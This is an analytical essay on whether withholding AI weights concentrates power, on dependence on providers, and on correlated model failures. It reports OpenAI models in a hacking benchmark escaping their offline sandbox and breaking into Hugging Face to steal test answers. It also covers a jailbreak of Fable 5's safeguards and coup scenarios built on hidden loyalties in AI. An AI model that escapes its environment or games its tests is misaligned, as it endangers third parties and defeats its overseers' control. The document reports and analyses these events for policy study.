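Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, so any of these groups can make a seizure of power fail by refusing. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this protection. They mean systems that would outperform top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The models of 2025 were far less capable than this.

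They describe three ways in which such systems could help someone to stage a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys one person. The chief executive of an AI company could have a hidden loyalty built into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match. Withholding bears most directly on exclusive access, which could develop as follows:

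1. Rising costs, a sudden speed-up in one company's progress or a government merger of AI projects leaves very few developers at the frontier.
2. Those developers keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and share less dangerous ones only after a delay.
3. AI systems take over AI research, so a delay of a few months becomes a large difference in ability.
4. The leaders of a project restrict their employees' access, replace many of them with AI and keep full access for themselves.

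The leaders could then use AI to develop weapons in secret, take control of military robots or find weaknesses in the constitution. They might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody stopped them.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased model. Without good oversight, they could begin to use it for their own ends without attracting attention, while the public saw only the company's older products.

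Publishing the weights would interrupt this sequence at the second step. Davidson and colleagues observe that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because others could resist. But executives planning a coup would be very unlikely to publish the model they needed for it, so the protection would have to come from other developers publishing models nearly as good.

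Those models might arrive too late even if they trailed by only a few months, as open models did at hacking in 2026. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automated AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. Three years is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. A lead of a few months, which gives a company a modest advantage today, could then give it an overwhelming one.

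The weights would also be of limited use without enough computers to run them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A newspaper with the same weights and enough hardware for ten copies would get equally good advice but could not investigate everything the company's AI workforce was doing. Other large companies, or a government with its own data centres, would have a better chance.

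Publishing weights could also help concentrate power. Among other defences, Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups and preventing the theft of versions without these guardrails. Users can strip the guardrails from an open model, so a general with enough hardware but no AI company could use one to plan a coup, though the general's opponents would have the model too. Any hidden loyalty in a published model would also remain in each copy until someone found and removed it.

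Developers can reduce exclusive access without publishing weights. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their capabilities with several independent groups and disclose how they use their computing power. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid putting all frontier development in a single project. A court, a legislature and a rival company with access to the same model could check one another without terrorists also getting access. But the people these measures are meant to restrain may be able to cancel them. Published weights are safer in that respect because nobody can take them back.

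All of this is a forecast about systems that did not exist in 2025, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize power. An analyst who includes a small chance of an AI-enabled coup in $C$, the countervailing risks of withholding, should count only the part of that risk that publishing the weights would prevent. That part may be close to zero if the danger comes from internal models that no developer would publish under either policy.

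### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much power a developer has over a government that uses its model. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that it could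 lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and pointed out that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

A federal court in California set aside a parallel designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under another law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the military to use Claude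 in an overseas operation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, according to Law & Crime, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" to justify the label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

Developers of withheld models ordinarily control what those models refuse to do, and the majority's reasoning treats that control as a possible national-security problem. Joel Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on this ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces rely on.

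Open weights would have solved most of that problem, since the Pentagon could have run Claude on its own computers and trained away the refusals. But open weights would also have weakened a private check on surveillance, leaving Anthropic with little more than licence terms to rely on. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil-liberties groups, backed Anthropic because of the dangers of applying AI to the large amounts of data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect.

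People who agree on what happened can therefore disagree about whether it counts as a risk or a benefit. Someone who thinks elected leaders should decide how to use military technology will count Anthropic's control as a countervailing risk of withholding, while someone who fears government surveillance more may count it as an ancillary benefit. That control was limited, because the government could bar the company from government business and even force its models off the market, as it did in June. The six-month supply requirement suggests that the Pentagon depended on Claude to some extent, but the episode is little evidence that a developer can dictate to a powerful state.

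### Governments and their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how police, soldiers and intelligence officers restrain the governments they serve. Governments risk losing the support of their forces if they harm the communities those forces come from, and individual officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did these jobs, both risks would shrink. Governments could also watch far more people, and might predict a protest and stop it before it had any effect.

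Withholding weights can concentrate power further when a government controls the developer. The government then has capable AI that its citizens and foreign journalists cannot examine or use, and the developer is unlikely to refuse its orders. Publishing the weights would let opposition groups run the same model on their own machines, so no provider could report their questions to the police. They might use it to translate leaked documents, search public financial records for corruption or protect their computers.

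Surveillance, however, also requires cameras, phone records and police, which the government has. It can also usually afford many more computers than its critics. If both sides download the same open model, the government can use it to read millions of messages a day, while a small newspaper uses it to read a few thousand documents. For surveillance, open weights probably strengthen a repressive government more than they strengthen its opponents.

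A provider in a democracy can refuse to serve a dictatorship only if it keeps the weights private and knows who the customer is. Releasing the weights helps a poorer dictatorship that cannot train its own model more than it helps China, which has its own developers. But the poorer dictatorship can already use strong Chinese open models, so one more American release of similar quality would add little to its power.

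### Rival countries

A country with much better AI than its rivals could use it to dominate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a temporary lead might become permanent. The leading country or company could file patents on an unprecedented scale, shape international rules to suit itself, or claim resources that nobody has yet exploited. In the extreme case, one country, company or person could end up with almost all the power in the world.

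Open weights reduce this danger most for countries that have no frontier developer. Brazil or Kenya could run a model without permission from the United States or China, and neither government could threaten to cut off access. They would still lack the newest models and have to buy chips abroad. Between the United States and China, the effect depends on which country's companies release weights. If only Chinese companies release strong models, American developers can study them while keeping their own work private. Chinese developers would have the same advantage if only American companies released theirs.

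A narrower gap between competitors also gives the leader less time to make its system safe, which Bostrom considered one of the most important drawbacks of openness. Suppose a developer finishes a very powerful system but needs another six months to make it safe. It can wait if it has a year's lead, but if its lead is only a month, it has to choose between safety and staying ahead. If many competitors are close behind, at least one of them may be willing to risk going ahead without the safety work. The same pressure discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

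If withholding preserves a lead that gives a developer time for safety work, that time counts as an ancillary benefit in $A$. Bostrom also thought that a few leading developers might agree on limits more easily than many would. But the benefit depends on how the leader uses its advantage. A cautious company might spend a six-month lead testing its system, while a government that wanted to dominate its rivals would probably use those months to extend its lead.

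## Dependence on a few providers

When a hospital relies on a closed model, the model runs on someone else's computers, and the developer or a government can change or end the hospital's access. This risk exists even if the developer has no wish to control anyone. A downloaded copy protects against much of it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested how well that protection works.

### How users lose a closed model

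Outages are the simplest case. A hospital with its own copy of a model avoids failures at the provider but has to keep its own servers running, and a large technology company may be better at this. Suppose the provider's service is down 0.1 percent of the time (about nine hours a year) and the hospital's server is down 0.5 percent of the time (about 44 hours). If the hospital uses both and they fail independently, it has no model for less than three minutes a year. A copy is therefore more useful as a backup than as a replacement.

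A provider can also raise its price, but customers seem to cope fairly well when there are several sellers. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that by August 2026 businesses were saving money by not always choosing the most sophisticated model, and that cheap open models gave them more alternatives. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5 were also cheaper than Anthropic's Fable 5, so customers who wanted to pay less did not need an open model.

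A closed model's retirement is harder to avoid, because only the developer can keep the model in service. AI Tool Briefing's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Dies June 27* reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 24 days' notice before it removed GPT-4.5 in 2026, and about 90 days' notice for o3. The announcement did not affect companies that used the models through OpenAI's API. A newer model may be better on average but worse for a hospital that has spent months checking the old one's answers.

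Refusals can affect honest users too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a wide margin catches more of the harmful ones. It usually sends a blocked request to a weaker model and tells the user. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic at first said it would switch models without telling users when requests were about developing frontier AI, but reversed this after complaints.

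Finally, a government can order the provider to cut customers off.

| Cause of the loss | What a downloaded copy prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Outage** | Failures at the provider | The user's own or rented machines fail |
| **Repricing** | A higher price for that model | Hardware, electricity or staff cost more |
| **Retirement** | Removal of that version | Nobody improves or supports it |
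| **Refusal** | The provider's filters, and any later tightening | The model still refuses until someone retrains it |
| **Government order** | An order to the developer | The government acts against the user, the cloud host or the chip supplier |

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. A small number of trusted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer.

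Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

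Officials issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several could do the same, including an open one from Moonshot AI. If so, the order prevented very little misuse. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

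The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Most subscribers would also soon have to pay extra for Fable 5, though Anthropic had already planned to end the free period when the order arrived.

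Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). But the model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it.

Most users also had alternatives. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and The Next Web reported that developers went back to those or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult reasoning test, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 45.7 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for Fable 5. That is a real loss of quality, but a hospital could still do most of its work.

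Others looked at open models. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes three new ones, from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.AI, that became available within days of the order. Many coding tools work with several models, so a team could often switch by changing one setting, but a hospital may have more to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their data-handling rules, promises to customers and validation procedures before moving work to another model.

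The number of people who moved to open models is easy to exaggerate. Gordon (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a popular platform for choosing among models. But they had overtaken American models there before the order could have had much effect. The AI Daily Brief found new interest in running models locally, but said it would be "wildly overstating it" to claim a mass switch.

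### What a backup is worth

The cost of losing a model depends on the best alternative. If the model is worth $v$ a day to a hospital, the alternative is worth $f$ a day, the interruption lasts $t$ days and switching costs $s$, the loss is

$$L = (v-f)t + s$$

Suppose the lost model is worth \$10,000 a day, another closed model \$8,000 and a downloaded open model \$6,000. Switching to either costs \$20,000, and the interruption lasts 19 days.

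- If the hospital loses one closed model, it switches to the other and loses \$58,000. The open model makes no difference.
- If it loses both closed models and has no open one, it loses \$190,000.
- If it loses both but has the open model, it loses \$96,000.

The June shutdown was like the first case. Governments outside the United States worry more about the second, in which the US government also restricts models from OpenAI and Google. By these figures, an open model would save the hospital \$94,000 in that case. If the chance of such an order were 2 percent a year, the backup would be worth about \$1,900 a year, which is less than the servers would cost. A backup would make much more sense for a hospital that already ran an open model for other work, or one whose patients would be in danger without any model.

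A downloaded copy of Fable 5 itself would have spared the hospitals the whole loss. But users can remove an open model's safeguards. Publishing Fable 5 would therefore have given everyone, including anyone who wanted to attack the hospitals, something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

### The off switch as a safeguard

Some people think a government should be able to switch off a model. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself would not release the version with fewer safeguards to the public. If users could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the government had reason to worry about that model too. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

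In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require leading companies to be able to shut down their models, and let the federal government act when a model poses a credible risk of catastrophe. One supporter calls this a "commonsense safeguard" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, backed a power to halt dangerous releases (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Other industries already use such switches. In refineries and chemical plants, for example, safety systems stop a process when conditions become hazardous (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*).

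A provider that hosts a model can cut off any user, whether a criminal or a hospital. In the formula for the net effect of withholding, the misuse this power prevents belongs in $T$ and the interruptions it causes belong in $C$. Publishing the weights removes both effects. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would be hard to reconcile with publishing its weights.

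Better rules could reduce the harm to hospitals while keeping the switch. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria, a notice period and a right of appeal. Officials would have to find in writing that the harm was broad and ongoing, and send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

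Requiring a written finding might have prevented the 19-day shutdown, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, but the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. Rules like these look risk-superior to an unrestricted power, since officials could still act quickly against a dangerous model but would find it harder to cut off users without good evidence. The rules would be less reassuring to foreign users, such as a hospital in Paris, because they have no vote in American elections.

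### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the test environment had no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages, used the flaw to get online, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the problems.

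The models then broke into Hugging Face to steal them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The models used a malicious dataset to run their own code on Hugging Face's machines, collected passwords and moved deeper into its network. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

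Hugging Face's monitoring system, which used AI, noticed the intrusion. Staff had to work out what the attacker had done and which passwords it had taken. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands and malicious code. Staff instead ran Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Speed mattered because an attacker can keep using a stolen password until someone cancels it.

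Fortune (2026) credited the Chinese model with detecting the attack as well, but Hugging Face's disclosure names GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards.

This is better evidence for open weights than the June shutdown, because staff urgently needed a model and an open one helped when the closed ones they tried would not. Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests, although the team was not under attack at the time.

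Vetted access to a closed model might also have solved the problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to analyse the logs with one, but a company has to apply for this access before it needs help.

Vetted access to a hosted model would also have meant sending the logs, and the passwords in them, to another company. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own. If Hugging Face had relied on OpenAI for the analysis, it would have handed the evidence to the company responsible for the attack and used that company's model to interpret it. Running an open model on the victim's own machines avoids this conflict of interest.

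The incident provides much less evidence about whether criminals would misuse open models, because the attackers were closed models run by their own developer. Hugging Face itself says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face to read the logs, even though it was several months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The incident therefore supports having some capable open model available, but it does not show that developers should publish their most powerful models.

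### What open weights leave in place

Hugging Face also had powerful computers and staff who work with AI models every day, which most victims lack. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If each takes up one byte, the weights alone need ten H100s, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Cohere's small open model runs on a single H100, but it is much less capable. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model before an attack, but a small clinic may have neither the money nor the staff to do so.

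Many people who use open models never download them, but pay a company to run them, as they would with a closed model. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, it offered the model only to paying subscribers and promised to release the weights the following week. A customer who switched to it that weekend replaced an American provider with a Chinese one. Once the weights were out, that customer could change hosts or run a private copy.

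Being able to change hosts helps less when most of them are in the same country. Nolan reports that the European Union gets about 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, and that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A French hospital running a Chinese model on an American company's servers could still lose access if the US government ordered the company to cut it off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls after a developer publishes its weights, if they apply them at the right chokepoints. Cloud services and chips are the obvious ones. Chips that the hospital already owns would keep working, but it might not be able to buy more.

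Users of open models also depend on the few developers that publish strong ones, many of them Chinese. The Chinese companies may stop publishing their models because they need the revenue or because Beijing tells them to. They may also find it harder to keep up. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* says that Chinese laboratories almost certainly caught up in large part through distillation, and that Anthropic built Fable 5 to resist it. If Fable 5 does resist distillation, open models could fall further behind even if developers keep publishing them.

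Governments that want to be less dependent can pay for alternatives. South Korea is running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and European politicians want to support Mistral, a French company whose models trail the American ones. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, suggests Europe build smaller models that need fewer computers. But Japan's government suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence, which would leave it dependent on another closed American provider.

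If developers stopped releasing new open models, a hospital using one would not notice at first, because its copy would keep working. But if the last open model was four months behind the best closed ones when it was released, the hospital's model would be 28 months behind two years later. The hospital could still use it to summarise patients' records, but would have much more trouble defending its network against attackers with a newer model.

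## Shared models and correlated failure

A hospital whose AI model stops working can send urgent patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital relies on the same model and has lost it too. Critics of withholding weights fear that it leads to monoculture, in which many users depend on one model or on models with the same flaws. There is good evidence that AI models share many of their mistakes, but much less evidence that publishing weights would change this.

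### Why it matters when failures coincide

Suppose that each of $n$ users has a probability $p$ of failing on a given day, and that $r$ is the correlation between any two of them. If $r$ is 0, one user's failure says nothing about another's. If it is 1, they all fail together or not at all. The expected number of failures is $np$ in every case, but the variance is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

Each user contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of users adds $r$ times as much. With many users there are far more pairs than individuals, so even a modest correlation has a large effect. For 100 hospitals that each fail on one day in a hundred:

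| Correlation | Expected failures per day | Standard deviation | Expected harm if it grows with the square of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **0.3** | 1 | 5.5 | 31 |
| **1** | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Correlation between failures raises the expected harm only when damage grows faster than the number of failures, as it often does. If one of 100 emergency departments closes, ambulances can take its patients to the others, but if all 100 close, the patients have nowhere to go. In the last column, we assume that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so its expected value is the variance plus the square of the mean. On that assumption, a model that all the hospitals shared would have to fail about 50 times less often than independent models to do as little harm.

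Correlation can also reduce harm. Suppose the hospitals all hold copies of the same patient records, so that one break-in would expose the records. The chance of at least one break-in on a given day is 63 percent if the hospitals fail independently, but 1 percent if they all fail together.

The value of $r$ also depends on the kind of failure. It is close to 1 for an outage or a bad update, which affects everyone who uses the hosted model. It is lower for a misread scan, because two hospitals with the same model see different patients. An analyst therefore needs a separate estimate of $r$ for each kind of failure.

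### The Windows precedent

Security experts had this argument about Microsoft long before large language models existed. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that nearly all personal computers had the same weaknesses because they ran the same operating system. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The Nimda and Slammer worms could spread quickly because each computer they reached probably ran the same software as the last.

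Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but is little use against a worm if it has the same flaw as the computer it replaces. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. Similarly, a hospital's second account with the same AI provider is little use against a flaw in that provider's model.

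A cap like that makes total failure rarer but partial failure more common. If 100 hospitals share a model that fails one day in 100, they are all affected on that day. If half of them use one such model and half use another, and the two fail independently, all 100 hospitals are affected on only one day in 10,000, but at least half are affected on about one day in 50. The cap is worth having if a failure at every hospital is much worse than a failure at half of them.

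One objection was that attackers target whatever is popular. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg pointed out that viruses regularly plagued Macintosh users when Apple had a larger market share. This is a reason to expect attacks on every popular system, but it is not evidence about how many computers a single attack can reach.

A dominant supplier can also add some variety to its own product. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make the system more resistant to viruses and worms. An AI company could similarly offer several versions of its model, though the versions might still make many of the same mistakes.

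### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Geer and colleagues worried about attacks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack or other shock. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

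Take three candidates who would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Suppose that recruiters put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The other rankings follow the Mallows model, which Kleinberg and Raghavan also use and which makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

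| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses recruiters** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each gets 6.19, instead of the 6.21 each could have had if both had kept their recruiters. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. With separate recruiters, the second firm has a good chance of noticing a candidate the first one missed.

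Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the recruiters are, a somewhat better algorithm exists that has this effect, if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. And the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with either method. Let $U_H$ be the expected value of the person hired by a firm that chooses first using recruiters. Let $U_{AH}$ be the value to a firm that chooses second using recruiters after its rival has used the algorithm, and $U_{HH}$ the value if its rival has also used recruiters. The combined value of the two hires is then

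$$W_{AA}=U_H+U_{AH}<U_H+U_{HH}=W_{HH}$$

where $W_{AA}$ is the total if both use the algorithm and $W_{HH}$ the total if both use recruiters. The equality on the left holds because the firm does equally well with either method, and the inequality follows from the second condition. If the algorithm is then made very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers it, but together they still do worse.

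The losses are usually small. The firms in the example above lose about 0.2 percent. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, the firms lose about 4 percent, and in another, each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. With some other patterns of error, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

The result still weakens the assumption that customers will create enough variety on their own. A hospital choosing the most accurate model has little reason to consider that its choice would make a national failure worse. The loss may also go unnoticed, because no single decision looks like a breakdown.

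### The case against worrying

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Critics often complain that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that employers still have the same number of jobs to fill, so the same number of people go without work, although they may be different people.

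That answer works for hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, but not for many other uses of AI. The number of missed tumours, for example, isn't fixed. If every hospital's model misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient receives a diagnosis in exchange.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms can be more accurate together than one alone. But they doubt that real algorithms are independent, and they point out that one algorithm can combine the judgements of many. In their simulations of a market with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates found the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. A hospital could likewise run a difficult scan through several AI models and compare the results, but it would still need models that make different mistakes.

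They also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit from hiring good people whom all the others have overlooked. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that firms could lose in one such market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. These results concern the quality of ordinary decisions, and do not cover an outage or attack that stops every user's work at once, where the harm can grow much faster than the number of failures.

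### What models inherit from shared parts

Two hospitals can use different models that were built from the same parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared parts lead to shared failures. They measured this by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate one would expect if the systems failed independently. For two systems with the same failure rate, the ratio is

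$$H=\frac{P(\text{both fail})}{p^2}=1+\frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

This ratio shows how much a second opinion helps. If two models each miss 5 percent of tumours independently, both miss a given tumour 0.25 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both miss it 1.7 percent of the time, so $H$ is 6.7. If they always fail together, the second opinion adds nothing and $H$ is 20.

Bommasani and colleagues first studied shared training data, using German credit records and American census records. They trained small models for two or three prediction tasks, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models for the different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from the records of different people in the same population. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often, with some exceptions. The average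 error rates were almost identical, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

They then tested shared base models and got mixed results. For images, they adapted a model called CLIP to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. To their surprise, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on CLIP. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data may have kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs.

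Models also shared more failures when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged base model than when they fine-tuned the whole model. But the number of parameters changed was a poor predictor of shared failures. In the language tests, a method that left 99.92 percent of the base model's parameters unchanged led to about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning.

An open model's derivatives may therefore keep some of its flaws and lose others. These experiments used small models and simple classification tasks, so they cannot show how often a modern model's derivatives keep a security weakness or a factual error about medicine.

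### Whether developers' models fail independently

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, hospitals could protect themselves by choosing different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' mistakes are related, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models on Hugging Face's and 71 on Stanford's Helm. In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 jobs.

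Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't count as similar just because both were often right. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from Writer, which has no publicly known connection to Google, chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time.

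These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They can't be used as $r$ in the variance formula, because calculating $r$ requires knowing how often both are wrong. They also don't show that the mostly proprietary models on Helm are less varied than the mostly open ones on Hugging Face, because the two sets of questions had different numbers of possible answers.

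Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes into account how confident each model is in each answer. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much they would agree by chance given their accuracy, their similarity is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

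Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Because the leaderboard tests open models, this is evidence against the claim that open release leads to variety. Many developers train on similar text, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models, so a new company's model can still make mistakes similar to those of existing models.

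Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' answers without showing them the correct ones. The judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

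### Hard questions and shared flaws

Models that share no flaws can still fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models never misread the easy half of a hospital's scans, and each independently misreads 20 percent of the hard half. Each model then misreads 10 percent of all scans, and both misread the same scan 2 percent of the time. If their errors were independent across all scans, both would misread the same scan only 1 percent of the time.

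Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the leaderboard data, estimating the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each model. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, had found that difficulty explained little of the trend in their own data.

But estimating difficulty can hide correlation. If all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the models' shared failures to the questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found no clear sign of correlation. It appeared when they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Helm may therefore show little monoculture either because its models are independent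 or because they are so alike that their correlation can't be detected from the data.

The results were clearer for the Hugging Face data. The models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect their developers and model families. The clusters did not match differences in accuracy or subject. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on that leaderboard.

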